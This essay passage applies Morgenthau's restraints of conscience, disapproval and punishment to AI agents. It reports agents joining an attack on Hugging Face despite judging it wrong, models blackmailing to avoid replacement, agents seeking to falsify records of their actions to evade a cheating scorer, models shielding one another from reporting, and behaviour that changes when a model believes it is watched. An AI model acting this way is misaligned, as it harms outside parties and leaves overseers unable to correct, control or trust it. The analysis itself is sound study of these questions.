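Conscience has the clearest counterpart in AI systems. Alignment training gives models something that works like a scruple, whether or not they feel anything. This scruple presumably stopped the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and better training seems to have strengthened it in later Claude models. But Morgenthau's strongest examples were acts that a government never considered. Many of the agents in these tests considered the forbidden act, recognised that it was wrong and did it anyway, as Maria Theresa did when she joined the partition of Poland.

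Disapproval from other AI systems occasionally restrains an agent. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for access to data, but first asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first one obeyed. So agents can enforce a standard on one another, in this case one that protected a person outside the group. More often, the group's example weakened restraint. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "peers doing it".

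Unlike Morgenthau's princes, most AI agents have no lasting reputation to lose, because each run ends and they usually keep no memory of it. Models that protect one another may also be less likely to report misconduct, which the peer-preservation researchers thought could undermine plans to use AI systems as overseers. Human disapproval affects models mainly through training, when people's ratings make some kinds of answer more likely. An agent in the middle of a task may never encounter disapproval, and none of the agents in METR's transcripts sought it out.

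Law applies to the companies and people who make and use AI systems, and no court can try a model. Developers can impose something like a legal penalty by retraining a model or switching it off. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. These measures stop a model from repeating the offence, but a penalty deters only if the offender expects it and changes its plans.

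In these tests, expecting a penalty often made behaviour worse. The threat of replacement led models to blackmail. The OpenAI agents believed an automated scorer would disqualify them for cheating, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify the record of their actions. Claude Opus 4 did behave better when it thought it was in a test, but this may have been because it thought it was being watched or because it did not believe the situation was real.

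In Morgenthau's account, the three penalties of conscience, disapproval and punishment reinforce one another. But AI systems have an unreliable conscience and face little disapproval from one another, and only people can punish them. People can do so only while they can find out what a system has done and still control the computers it runs on.
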